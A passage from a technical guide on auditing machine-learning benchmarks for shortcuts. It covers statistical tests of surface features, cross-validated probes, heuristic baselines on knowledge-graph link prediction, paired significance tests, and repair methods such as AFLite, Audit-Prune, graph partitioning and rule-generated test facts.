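Degree counts all of an entity's links, while popularity counts only those with the query relation. Suppose at least ten countries and awards in a film graph have more links than any profession. Ranking by degree then puts no profession in the top ten for the query profession(q, ?), while ranking by popularity may put "actor" first. Shomer and colleagues did not test popularity, and their degree test left out all ten benchmarks on which Meilicke and colleagues later found that popularity has a higher Hits@10 than personalized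 PageRank (PPR).

### Step 4: Test surface features on held-out folds

Surface features are properties such as length, punctuation or single words. One can test them individually before combining them in a classifier. Gardner and colleagues propose a standard test of proportions for this. If a feature occurs n times, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a particular label, and p₀ is the share expected if the feature carried no information, then

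z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀ × (1 − p₀) / n).

SNLI has three labels of about equal frequency, so p₀ is 1/3. Suppose a word occurs 900 times, 390 of them in examples labeled contradiction. Then p̂ is 0.433, the standard error is √(0.222/900) ≈ 0.0157, and z is 0.1/0.0157 ≈ 6.4.

Testing 28,000 words will produce some high z values by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate of 1% by the number of words. This raises the threshold for z to about 4.96, which the example still exceeds. If the word occurred only 90 times, 39 of them in contradictions, p̂ would be the same but z would be only 2.0. Pointwise mutual information, the measure Gururangan and colleagues used, would be the same in both cases because it depends only on p̂.

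Gardner and colleagues found many more suspicious words in SNLI than the earlier analysis had suggested, including ordinary ones such as "for", "to" and "there". To test whether these words affect a trained model's predictions, they gave it single words with no other text. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The first group raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the second. Single words are very unnatural inputs, so the effect could differ in whole sentences.

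A high z doesn't necessarily mean that the signal is large. Suppose there are two labels, and a person collecting examples rejects a share r of those in which a word occurs with the second label. The share of the word's remaining occurrences with the first label is then

1 / (2 − r).

With r = 0.1, the share is 52.6%, however much data the person collects. But z grows with the data, from about 1.7 after 1,000 occurrences to past 4.96 after roughly 8,900. More data makes the same small bias easier to detect but no more useful to a model, so an audit should report p̂ as well as z. The formula also assumes that occurrences are independent, which is doubtful if one person wrote many of the examples.

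**A six-feature audit of truthfulness questions.** Several weak features can add up to a strong signal. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) audited TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, in *Judging by the Cover*. The version they audited pairs a true and a false answer for each of 790 questions. They measured six features of each answer: the number of negation words, whether it opens with a negation word, the rate of hedging words, the number of words, their average length and how varied the vocabulary is. They then trained a logistic regression, a weighted sum of the features, to tell true answers from false ones without the questions.

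Namjoo and colleagues scored the classifier by five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts, or folds, and tests on each part after training on the other four. They kept both answers to a question in the same fold. The classifier labeled 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Its AUC was 0.715, with a 95% interval of 0.691 to 0.740, which they calculated by repeatedly resampling whole questions. They also describe a permutation test, which randomly swaps the labels within pairs and reruns the audit up to 10,000 times to measure how often the swapped labels score as well as the real ones.

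Without the negation count, accuracy fell to 62.5%. This feature is hard to judge because the true answer to a question about a misconception is often a denial, so the signal may come partly from the subject rather than from how people wrote the answers. The audit shows that the signal is available but does not identify its source.

The same six features gave very different results on 13 other benchmarks. On HaluEval QA, a collection of correct and invented answers, the AUC was 0.973, largely because the invented answers averaged 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. Another benchmark, HaluBench, took 10,000 of its items from HaluEval QA, and the AUC on those was 0.971. At the other extreme, the AUC on PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge, was 0.509. Namjoo and colleagues compare AUCs because accuracy is misleading when one label is more common. On two benchmarks, the classifier's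 accuracy was high but no higher than it would be from always choosing the most common label.

**Training on the test set.** Many benchmarks have no training set, and a separate one might not share all the quirks of the test set. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, therefore apply cross-validation to the test questions themselves. They studied benchmarks that ask questions about images or videos, and trained a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the text of the questions and answer options in four folds. They then tested it on the fifth without showing it any images. Comparing this score with the model's score before the training separates what it already knew from what it learned from the other questions:

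| Benchmark | Before training | After training on the other folds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(The changes come from unrounded scores.) On MMMU, which tests specialist knowledge, the stronger model GPT-4o answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image. Its success probably comes from general knowledge, because the training taught Qwen2-7B almost nothing on this benchmark. VSI-Bench's questions come from templates, and Qwen2-7B could learn their regularities. For example, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2".

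How the folds are divided can affect the result. Random folds can put questions about the same room in both the training and test parts. When Brown and colleagues kept each room's questions together on VSI-Bench, the score of a second probe, a set of decision trees using hand-made features, fell from 43.0 to 38.8. Guessing the most frequent answer to each type of question scores 34.0. The language model's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0. In a knowledge graph, the equivalent precaution is to keep both queries from a triple, and any triples that restate it, in the same fold.

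Hand-made features can also contain the answer by accident. Brown and colleagues suggest shuffling the labels of the held-out fold and checking that none of its feature values change. They warn against comparing the probe's score with ordinary model scores, because the probe learns from correct answers that a model under evaluation never sees. A low score doesn't rule out shortcuts, since a better probe might find more. Repeated runs on CV-Bench gave gains between about 13 and 18 points.

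### Step 5: Run the same heuristics on the parent dataset

A heuristic's high score on the finished benchmark doesn't show whether the signal was already in the parent dataset or came from the benchmark's construction. Running the same heuristic on the parent dataset, with the same code and tie handling, gives a score to compare against. A smaller graph alone raises Hits@10, so the fairest comparison ranks the same candidates in both graphs.

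The test of proportions also works here if p₀ is the parent's share instead of an equal share for every label. Actors make up 66.2% of the profession triples in FB v3 and 20.7% in FB15k-237. Even if FB v3 had only 100 profession triples, z would be

(0.662 − 0.207) / √(0.207 × 0.793 / 100) ≈ 11.2,

so chance is a very unlikely explanation. This version of the test doesn't assume that popularity should be uninformative, only that the construction procedure should leave it unchanged.

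The parent dataset may have its own shortcuts, as WN18RR does, so a similar score on both doesn't show that the benchmark is free of them. A repair can also make the parent unusually hard for one heuristic, as FB15k-237 is for PPR. Where possible, the audit should also check the raw data.

When a benchmark has no parent, the builder may still be able to generate new examples. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to make 10,000 training questions about other rooms. After training on them, a video model improved by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. Most of the useful regularities must therefore come from the procedure and its source material, not from the questions in the test set. Some of these regularities also exist outside the benchmark. For instance, dishwashers barely vary in size, so a model can estimate their size without seeing them.

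### Step 6: Rebuild the benchmark with other settings and seeds

A published benchmark is one random result of its construction procedure. Rebuilding it with the same settings but different random seeds shows whether the shortcut is typical of the procedure or specific to that sample. Changing the settings then shows which construction decisions strengthen the shortcut. Heuristics are well suited to testing these rebuilt versions because they need no training.

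The rebuilt versions of FB15k-237 described above show why the spread between seeds matters. When Shomer and colleagues raised the cap on training neighbours from 50 to 100, PPR's average Hits@10 fell by 7.4 points. They published only the averages over three seeds, so it is unclear whether the cap caused the fall. If they held out a tenth of the triples, each version had at least 3,000 test queries, and choosing different queries would typically change a version's score by less than one point. A new seed selects a different part of the graph, which could have a much larger effect.

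If s is the standard deviation of scores across seeds, a 95% interval for the mean score is about ±2.5s with three seeds and ±0.7s with ten. With a standard deviation of three points, that is ±7.5 points for three seeds and ±2.1 for ten. Three seeds are therefore enough to detect a shortcut that raises the score by 30 points, but too few to compare settings with similar scores.

Rebuilding covers only the settings the auditor tries, and it can't show whether a different construction procedure would avoid the shortcut.

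### Step 7: Report each result beside chance and the best model

A heuristic's score is easier to interpret as a share of the distance between chance and the best model:

share recovered = (heuristic − chance) / (best model − chance).

The table applies this to four of the benchmarks discussed above, with Hits@10 in per cent. The best models are the supervised ones that Shomer and colleagues listed, so better models would lower the shares.

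| Benchmark | Heuristic | Chance | Heuristic's score | Best listed model | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN v1 | PPR | 1.1 | 77.1 | 82.6 | 93% |
| FB v1 | PPR | 0.9 | 41.2 | 60.7 | 67% |
| FB-100 | Popularity | 0.4 | 48.5 | 37.1 | 131% |
| FB15k-237 | PPR | 0.07 | 2.7 | 66.6 | 4% |

**Baselines written by a language model.** The formula follows Ellington, Wang and colleagues' *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026), where the lower reference point is a trivial predictor, such as one that always guesses the most common label. They took 36 prediction tasks from scientific papers that introduced deep-learning methods, mostly in leading journals. They asked the language model Claude Opus 5 to write a reasonable baseline for each task, without pretrained models and with a limit of 30 minutes on an ordinary processor. The typical baseline achieved 95.5% of the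 published method's improvement over the trivial predictor, and the baselines matched or beat the published method on 12 tasks.

These baselines receive the complete input, so a high score shows that a simpler method is enough, not that the benchmark has a shortcut. Some of the baselines may not be very simple either, since 47 of the 157 programs that produced a score used a neural-network library. Low scores are also hard to interpret. The baselines recovered less than half the distance on six tasks, all of which supplied raw sequences or molecular structures. Each of the six had at least one failed attempt, so the language model may just have struggled to write a working program. To audit for shortcuts, one could give the same system only part of the input and ask for the best predictor it can build.

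**Uncertainty on a small test set.** The standard error of a share p over n independent queries is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the 376 queries from WN v1's 188 test triples, this is 2.2 percentage points for PPR's 77.1% and 2.0 for the best model's 82.6%. If the two scores came from separate sets of queries, the standard error of their difference would be

√(2.2² + 2.0²) ≈ 2.9 points.

The difference is 5.5 points, with a 95% interval of about −0.2 to 11.2. The interval includes zero, so these figures barely distinguish a trained neural network from a score that ignores the relations. The two queries from a triple may also succeed or fail together. If they always did, there would be only 188 independent results, and the interval would widen to −2.6 to 13.6.

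**Why a paired test is better.** PPR and the model answered the same queries, and a calculation that treats the scores as separate ignores this. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons because they can detect smaller differences without any extra data. The variance of the difference between methods A and B is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B),

where the covariance is large if both methods tend to succeed on the same queries. For right-or-wrong results, McNemar's test needs only the queries on which the methods disagree. If b is the number that only the model gets right and c the number that only PPR gets right, then

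z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

The published percentages correspond to about 311 right answers for the model and 290 for PPR, so b − c is about 21. They don't reveal b + c, which could be small or large:

| | Both right | Only the model right | Only PPR right | Both wrong | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the same successes | 286 | 25 | 4 | 61 | 3.9 |
| Unrelated successes | 240 | 71 | 50 | 15 | 1.9 |

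The first row would be clear evidence that the model is better, since z is well above the usual threshold of 1.96, but the second row would not. Telling which row is closer to the truth requires comparing the results query by query, so auditors should publish the rank of the right answer for every query.

McNemar's test treats the two queries from a triple as independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a standard error for paired comparisons that allows for such clusters of related queries. Let d be the model's result minus PPR's on each query (1, 0 or −1), and d̄ its average. One sums d − d̄ within each triple, squares each sum, takes the square root of their total and divides by the number of queries. For three or more methods, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes an analysis of variance that reduces to the paired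 test for two. None of these formulas includes the variation between training runs, so a trained model's score should come from several runs.

The paired counts are useful even when two scores are equal, because equal scores can come from finding different failures. On AFTraj, another of the failure benchmarks that Xu and Gao audited, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that reads one step at a time each found 82 of 163 failures. Only 36 of these were the same, so each found 46 that the other missed, and GPT-4.1 must have used information other than the classifier's cue.

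A second metric can reveal a difference that the first misses. On Aegis, which asks for the set of agents responsible for a failure, blaming every agent gets an F1 score of 49.2%, compared with 50.0% for GPT-4.1. The 95% interval for the difference is −1.3 to 2.8 points. If only an exactly correct set counts, blaming every agent scores 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scores 20.7%. Hits@10 can similarly hide a heuristic's failure to pick out the right entity, because it gives full credit whenever that entity is ranked in the top ten. An audit of a ranking benchmark should therefore also report MRR and Hits@1.

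## Repairing a benchmark and checking the repair

Once an audit has found a shortcut, the builder can change the construction procedure, remove the examples that contain the shortcut, or generate test facts from rules chosen in advance. A new procedure keeps real facts but may preserve other shortcuts. Removing examples shrinks the dataset, and generated facts are less realistic. Each repair therefore needs its own audit, using heuristics that the repair was not designed to defeat.

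### Cutting a graph where it has few links

Shomer and colleagues replaced snowball sampling with graph partitioning, which divides a graph into groups with many links inside them and few between them. If the short paths between two entities run mostly through their own group, removing the rest of the graph should leave their distance unchanged. This should hold for both right and wrong answers, so the gap between their distances should stay close to that in the parent dataset.

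They used one of two standard partitioning methods, depending on the dataset. Spectral clustering looks for a division with a low normalised cut, which for two groups A and B is

Ncut(A, B) = cut(A, B) / vol(A) + cut(A, B) / vol(B).

Here cut(A, B) is the number of links between the groups, and vol(A) is the sum of the degrees of the entities in A. Suppose the degrees in a graph add up to 2,000. Cutting ten links to make two equal halves gives 10/1,000 + 10/1,000 = 0.02. Splitting off a single entity with two links cuts fewer links but gives 2/2 + 2/1,998, or about 1. The measure is therefore lower when the groups are large and have few links between them. The Louvain method starts with every entity in its own group and moves entities into neighbouring groups as long as this raises the share of links inside groups above what chance would produce. It then treats each group as a single node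 and repeats the process.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Partition the parent dataset.
2. Choose two or three partitions whose properties resemble the parent's.
3. Use one as the training graph and each of the others as a separate inference graph. For benchmarks with familiar relations, delete inference triples whose relation does not occur in the training graph.
4. Hold out a random 10% of each inference graph for testing.

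This cut preserves more links than snowball sampling. The three graphs from FB15k-237 together contain about half of its entities and 48% of its triples. FB-25, the snowball version with the most triples, contains about 64% of the entities but only about 39% of the triples. The new inference graphs have about 20 known facts per entity, close to the 19 in FB15k-237.

### Distance before and after the repair

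The table gives PPR's mean Hits@10 in per cent and the mean distance gap. "Old" refers to the earlier inductive benchmarks from the same parent.

| Parent dataset | PPR, parent | PPR, old | PPR, new | Gap, parent | Gap, old | Gap, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New entities** | | | | | | |
| WN18RR | 46.2 | 66.0 | 45.1 | 4.1 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| CoDEx-M | 9.0 | 21.1 | 11.2 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
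| Hetionet | 2.4 | – | 2.7 | 0.55 | – | 0.29 |
| **New entities and relations** | | | | | | |
| FB15k-237 | 2.7 | 21.4 | 10.8 | 0.46 | 2.42 | 0.48 |
| CoDEx-M | 9.0 | – | 13.2 | 0.20 | – | 0.42 |

In the three families with older versions, PPR's score fell by 32%, 47% and 50%, an average of 43%. Shomer and colleagues write that it is 78% lower on average, but that figure matches the average percentage by which the old scores are higher than the new ones (46%, 88% and 98%).

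The distance gaps in the new datasets are close to those in their parents, partly because Shomer and colleagues chose partitions that resembled the parents. PPR still scores four times as high on the new version of FB15k-237 as on the original, even though the gap is almost the same. The new inference graphs have only 1,835 and 2,606 candidates, compared with 14,541 in the original. Their test triples can also connect entities that already have a direct link, which the original rules out.

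The two WordNet inference graphs differ widely. On the first, the gap is 4.87 and PPR scores 66.2%, as high as on the old benchmarks. On the second, the gap is 1.47 and PPR scores 24.0%. Neither score is close to the parent's 46.2%, although their average is. The best supervised model, NBFNet, scores 75.5% and 29.4%, so PPR, which ignores the relations, still reaches more than 80% of the best supervised result on both graphs. Some of this comes from the parent, where PPR was already strong.

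The repair worked better on the two Hetionet graphs, where PPR scores 3.2% and 2.2%, while the best supervised models score 72.8% and 85.1%. Across all nine new inference graphs, PPR scores 61% lower on average than the best supervised model, compared with roughly 15% to 22% lower on the old benchmarks.

Shomer and colleagues also conclude that the new benchmarks are harder, because most models' average scores fell, but the change in difficulty varies by graph and model. NBFNet's average on the WordNet versions dropped from 72.2% to 52.5%, although its score on the first new graph was higher than before. On the FB15k-237 versions, its average rose from 24.8% to 26.9%.

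### A second audit of the same graphs

Meilicke and colleagues' one-step baseline, described above, tests whether exploiting simple regularities still raises scores on the new graphs. A companion page from the University of Mannheim gives the baseline's results on seven of the nine inference graphs, and those of popularity ranking alone. The table combines these with Shomer and colleagues' scores, all as Hits@10 percentages.

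| Inference graph | PPR | Popularity | One-step baseline | ULTRA | Best supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New entities** | | | | | |
| WN18RR, first | 66.2 | 2.8 | 66.6 | 71.9 | 75.5 |
| WN18RR, second | 24.0 | 21.1 | 43.0 | 38.8 | 29.4 |
| CoDEx-M | 11.2 | 22.0 | 44.2 | 46.6 | 43.6 |
| **New entities and relations** | | | | | |
| FB15k-237, first | 9.1 | 49.9 | 64.4 | 69.6 | 27.5 |
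| FB15k-237, second | 12.4 | 35.8 | 59.6 | 64.5 | 33.3 |
| CoDEx-M, first | 10.9 | 28.3 | 44.3 | 45.7 | 47.7 |
| CoDEx-M, second | 15.4 | 60.6 | 87.5 | 91.3 | 26.5 |

The baseline averages 58.5% and ULTRA 61.2%, and the two never differ by more than about five points. On three of the four graphs with new relations, popularity ranking alone beats the best supervised model, probably because it takes its counts from the inference graph.

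The FB15k-237 family shows most clearly that removing one shortcut can leave another in place. Partitioning halved PPR's average score, from 21.4% to 10.8%, but popularity's average hardly changed, going from 41.8% on the old versions to 42.8% on the new ones. Shomer and colleagues designed the repair to preserve distances, but it still puts every entity on only one side of the cut. Meilicke and colleagues attribute the frequency bias to that strict separation.

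Most of the popularity signal seems to come from the parent graph rather than from partitioning. On FB15k-237, Safavi and Koutra's frequency ranking had an MRR of 23.6%, and popularity averages 24.9% on the two new graphs. The second CoDEx-M graph with new relations is an exception, where popularity has an MRR of 35.9%, compared with 13.5% on the parent. That difference is large, although the evaluations used different code.

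The second audit omits the two Hetionet graphs, where the supervised models' lead over PPR is largest. Running the baseline there would show whether that lead requires anything beyond direct links and common answers.

The standard version of ULTRA had been trained on three of the parent datasets, so its training data may also have included some of the new test triples. Shomer and colleagues therefore trained three more versions, each without one of those datasets, and tested each version on the graphs cut from the dataset it left out. The largest drop in Hits@10 was from 50.4% to 45.7%, and on four of the seven affected graphs the score changed by less than one percentage point. Leaving out a dataset also makes the training data less varied, so the drops may overstate the effect of leakage.

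Despite these alternatives, *KGPFN* (2026), which presents a pretrained model for knowledge graphs, still includes the old FB, WN, NELL and ILPC benchmarks in its evaluation.

### Filtering out predictable examples

Filtering removes the examples that a simple classifier can solve too easily and leaves the rest unchanged. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced a filtering method called AFLite for a benchmark of commonsense reasoning. In a typical problem, Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, so one of them had less time to get ready for school, and the task is to decide which one. Its twin replaces "less" with "more", which reverses the answer.

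AFLite works as follows:

1. Train a language model on a small part of the data, and use it to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers. Discard the part used for training.
2. Randomly divide the remaining examples into two parts. Train a linear classifier on one part and use it to predict the labels of the other. Repeat this with many random divisions.
3. Give each example a predictability score:

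   score = number of correct predictions / number of all predictions made while the example was held out.

4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round and only if they exceed a threshold.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until few examples exceed the threshold or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

For WinoGrande, each round of filtering used 64 classifiers and removed up to 500 examples with a score of at least 0.75. In one removed pair of sentences, a monkey loved the balls but ignored the blocks, and the task was to tell which it found exciting in one sentence and which it found dull in the other. "Exciting" matches the tone of "loved" and "dull" that of "ignored", so matching tone is enough to find the answer. A filter based on single words would probably miss this pattern.

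AFLite also weakened the protection that twins provide. Twins are nearly identical sentences with opposite answers, which makes word associations less useful for solving them. AFLite scores each sentence separately, so it sometimes removed only one of the two, and about a third of the remaining problems have no twin.

### How the result depends on the filtering model

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied AFLite to SNLI, a sentence-pair dataset with three labels. They compared three filtering models, ESIM with GloVe (an older model based on fixed word vectors) and the more capable BERT and RoBERTa. The table shows the solvers' accuracy, in per cent, on each version of the dataset.

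| | Original SNLI | Filtered with ESIM and GloVe | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 550,000 | 138,000 | 109,000 | 92,000 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, second sentence only | 72.0 | 53.6 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

A smaller training set doesn't explain the drop, because RoBERTa reached 88.3% after training on 92,000 randomly chosen original examples. But filtering makes the benchmark harder for some models than others. RoBERTa leads BERT by 1.3 points on the original data and by 9.6 points on the data filtered with BERT. When the data is filtered with RoBERTa instead, its lead is 5.6 points. A comparison on filtered data can therefore penalise the model used for filtering, just as a comparison on hard negatives can penalise the model that generated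 them.

Even the strictest filter, which removed 83% of the training examples, left part of the original shortcut in place. A model that saw only the second sentence still scored 48.5%, while guessing would score about 33% if the three labels were still balanced.

People's scores also fell by 10.3 points. Le Bras and colleagues calculated these scores from the five labels that annotators had given each example in the original dataset. So the fall means that AFLite kept a larger share of the examples on which annotators disagreed than of those on which they agreed. The researchers acknowledge that AFLite can remove examples that are easy for legitimate reasons.

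A test on other datasets gives better evidence that the filter removed misleading signals. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a more lightly filtered version of SNLI with 182,000 examples, then tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share many words although the first does not imply the second. On three types of such pairs, it scored 94.1%, 46.3% and 38.5%, compared with 88.4%, 28.2% and 21.7% after training on all of SNLI. Training on a random subset of the same size gave lower scores than the full data on all three. The gain over the full dataset did not extend to images. An image classifier trained on a filtered 40% of ImageNet scored 10.4% on a collection of difficult photographs, compared with 8.5% for a random 40% and 20.6% for the full dataset.

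### Pruning by named features

AFLite doesn't identify the signal that makes an example predictable. Namjoo and colleagues instead pruned TruthfulQA using the six surface features from their audit, such as the number of negation words. Their method, Audit-Prune, removes whole pairs of answers, so each remaining question still has one true and one false answer.

For each pair, the method measures how much the two answers differ in each feature. If the difference goes in the same direction as the average difference in the dataset, it adds to the pair's score:

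score = Σ |β_f| × |Δz_f|, summed over the features f whose difference matches the average direction.

Here β_f is the weight that the audit's classifier gives to the feature, and Δz_f is the feature's difference within the pair, in standard deviations. True answers contain more negations on average, so a pair whose true answer is "Nothing happens" and whose false answer has no negation would get a high score.

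Audit-Prune removes the pair with the highest score, retrains the classifier and repeats until the AUC falls to a target of 0.53. It then restores any removed pair that doesn't push the AUC back above the target. The method kept 476 of 790 pairs and lowered the AUC from 0.715 to 0.528. When AFLite kept the same number of pairs, the AUC was 0.603. This comparison favours Audit-Prune because the method optimises AUC, the measure used in the test.

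The methods differ greatly in how much data they keep:

| Dataset and method | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, AFLite with RoBERTa | 550,000 | 92,000 | 17% |
| SNLI, AFLite with ESIM and GloVe | 550,000 | 138,000 | 25% |
| WinoGrande, AFLite | 43,972 | 12,282 | 28% |
| TruthfulQA, Audit-Prune | 790 | 476 | 60% |

These shares also depend on the thresholds and on how strong the signal was, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The roughly 31,000 problems that AFLite removed from WinoGrande are still available as extra training data.

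Audit-Prune removes a much larger share of some categories than of others. Only one of ten politics questions, three of 16 nutrition questions and six of 22 superstition questions remain, while all 11 questions in one category about locations survive. Namjoo and colleagues still describe the pruning as broad, since all 37 categories keep at least one pair. The word "nothing", which occurs in 61 true answers and no false ones, may explain some of the unevenness. It is often the correct reply to a question about what a superstition will cause, so removing the cue also removes part of the subject matter.

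To check the repair, Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on the full and pruned datasets, then tested them on 131 new questions whose surface cues pointed to the false answer. Pruning improved eight of nine classifiers that used language-model representations, and five of the improvements were statistically significant. One classifier, based on Llama-3.2-3B, rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. On another 131 questions without deliberately reversed cues, none of the nine changed significantly.

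A classifier that used only the six features got every reversed pair wrong, even after training on the pruned data. An AUC of 0.528 is close to chance, but the classifier still learned the same misleading rule from the remaining signal. The audit also covers only these six features. Namjoo and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which a fine-tuned language model, given only the answer options, reached 83% on the full benchmark. They did not repeat it on the pruned version.

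### Building test facts from known rules

Filtering can only select from existing examples. In *Revisiting Inferential Benchmarks for Knowledge Graph Completion*, Liu, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023) instead generated test facts with known justifications. They made rules by taking general patterns, such as "if x has relation R to y, then y has relation R to x", and filling in actual relations from a graph. For benchmarks based on the Freebase and WordNet graphs, they kept the rules that applied most often.

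They then applied each rule to the graph and collected the new triples it produced. They split a sample of these into training, validation and test sets in a ratio of 8:1:1, and added the entire original graph to the training set. Unlike a random split of an ordinary graph, this guarantees that the training set contains examples of each rule in use and that the known facts support every test triple.

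Liu and colleagues chose negatives to catch systems that learn a simpler, wrong rule. One of their examples is:

x is a parent of y, and x gave birth to y → x is the mother of y.

A system that learns only "x is a parent of y → x is the mother of y" will get all the mothers right. A random negative that names an unrelated person will not expose the mistake, but a father will. They compared random negatives with three more targeted kinds:

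- **Relevance-based negatives** combine relations from the rules' conclusions with entities that occur in the facts supporting the rules.
- **Position-aware negatives** replace an entity with one that already occurs in the same position of the same relation, much like type-matched negatives.
- **Query-guided negatives** come from dropping one or more conditions from a rule and applying the simplified version.

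The table gives the average AUC, in per cent, of eight systems on Freebase benchmarks for two patterns. Symmetry is the reversal pattern described above, and intersection requires two relations between the same entities, as in the mother rule.

| Negatives | Symmetry | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.9 | 96.0 |
| Relevance-based | 88.0 | 91.7 |
| Position-aware | 85.5 | 89.3 |
| Query-guided | – | 85.6 |

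The rule learner AnyBURL shows why such negatives are useful. It can't express rules of the triangle pattern, which has three conditions, but it learned simplified versions with fewer conditions. These could derive the conclusions of 99.5% of the triangle rules, but they also cover many wrong answers.

The query-guided negatives introduced another shortcut, however. Liu and colleagues included a simple baseline that accepts a triple if each entity has already occurred with the relation. On the symmetry benchmark with position-aware negatives, it accepts everything and is right half the time. On the intersection benchmark with query-guided negatives, it accepts 51% of the true triples and only about 5% of the false ones, for an accuracy of 73%. Apparently, a simplified rule can link entities that have never occurred with the relation in the rule's conclusion, so many of these negatives are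 easy to reject. The trained systems do better than the baseline, but part of their score could come from the same cue.

Some labels may also be wrong. The rules can produce more conclusions than the benchmark samples, and the published procedure excludes only the sampled ones from the negatives. Unless the software has an additional check, a valid conclusion that was not sampled could be labelled false.

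The main sacrifice is realism. Liu and colleagues accept rules that make no sense, such as "x speaks y → x is located in y", because they want to test whether a system can learn a pattern, whatever its meaning. The rules also have no exceptions, unlike most regularities in real graphs. High scores show that a system can learn rules of a given form from examples, but not that it can predict which real facts are missing.

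### Attaching new entities to a known graph

Semi-inductive benchmarks address the frequency bias by dropping the strict separation of entities. The test entities are new, but they connect to the graph the system was trained on, as when a new product is added to an existing category. Kochsiek and Gemulla (2023), in *A Benchmark for Semi-Inductive Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs*, built one called Wikidata5M-SI from a graph of about 4.6 million entities and 20.6 million training triples.

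The benchmark removes 500 entities for validation and 500 for testing, each with between 11 and 20 facts. This range excludes entities such as "human" that would not be new to a real system, but leaves enough facts to describe the new ones. The benchmark keeps 11 facts for each removed entity, and a system has to predict one of them from up to ten others.

Removing these entities deleted at most 20,000 triples, less than 0.1% of the total. "Actor" stays in the graph with nearly all of its links, so the removal can hardly have changed how common each answer is or how far apart the remaining entities are.

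Popularity may still be a strong heuristic. Kochsiek and Gemulla kept the facts with the most frequent relations, such as "instance of" and "country", which tend to have a few common answers. In every query, the model is also given the new entity and has to predict a known one, the direction in which popularity worked best for professions. They don't report results for ranking by popularity, but one of their tests is similar. A version of ComplEx that gives every new entity the same vector, so it can't distinguish between them, had an MRR of 12.4%. The best model without text reached 33.3% with ten known facts about each entity.

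The benchmark also has versions with names and written descriptions. In a sample of 100 validation triples, the description contained the answer in 44 cases, and a reader could deduce it from the description in another ten. The best model with descriptions had an MRR of 47.0% without any known facts about the new entity. Extracting answers from text is useful in practice, but it is a different ability from reasoning over a graph, so researchers should report the two kinds of score separately.

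This design can't test whether a model transfers to an entirely new graph, which is what pretrained models such as ULTRA are built to do. Kochsiek and Gemulla also wanted to include NBFNet and NodePiece, two of the main methods on the inductive benchmarks, but this benchmark is so large that the available software ran out of memory.

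## Deciding what scores still show once a shortcut is known

Researchers often draw three conclusions from one successful heuristic: the benchmark contains a shortcut, a particular model uses it, and the model's score is therefore undeserved. Each conclusion needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The benchmark contains a shortcut | A heuristic that lacks necessary information scores well above chance, and the construction procedure created or strengthened its signal |
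| A given model uses the shortcut | The model's answers change or fail when somebody alters, removes or reverses the signal |
| The signal is illegitimate | The signal is weaker where people will use the model, or it bypasses the ability the benchmark is meant to measure |

The audits described above mostly support the claim that a shortcut exists, not that any particular model uses it.

### Equal scores can come from different methods

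For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of the language model BERT on MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset mentioned above. The copies differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of the training examples. Their accuracy on MultiNLI ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. But on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies that did relatively well on word-order tests used syntax, while the others behaved much as if word order didn't matter.

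Knowledge-graph models can differ in the same way. On 39 inductive benchmarks, Pradel's best network averaged an MRR of 36.3%, close to the 37.1% that Pradel measured for ULTRA. On a fortieth, FBNELL, Pradel's network scored 10.6% and ULTRA 47.3%. FBNELL's inference graph contains five entities without any known facts. The network gave all five the same arbitrary score, which happened to be higher than every other candidate's, so they took the top five places for almost every query. No other benchmark in the set contains such entities, so the other 39 scores did not reflect this weakness.

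As the paired comparisons above showed, published averages don't reveal how many queries a model and a heuristic both solve, but they do set limits. If the model solves a share M of the queries and the heuristic a share H, the share that both solve must be

at least M + H − 1 (or 0, if that is negative), and at most the smaller of M and H.

On FB v1, the best supervised model scores 60.7% and PPR scores 41.2%, so the share of test cases that both solve could be anywhere from 1.9% to 41.2%. Even if the model solved every case that PPR solves, that wouldn't prove that it uses distance, because it could have found the same answers another way.

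### Three tests of whether a model uses a shortcut

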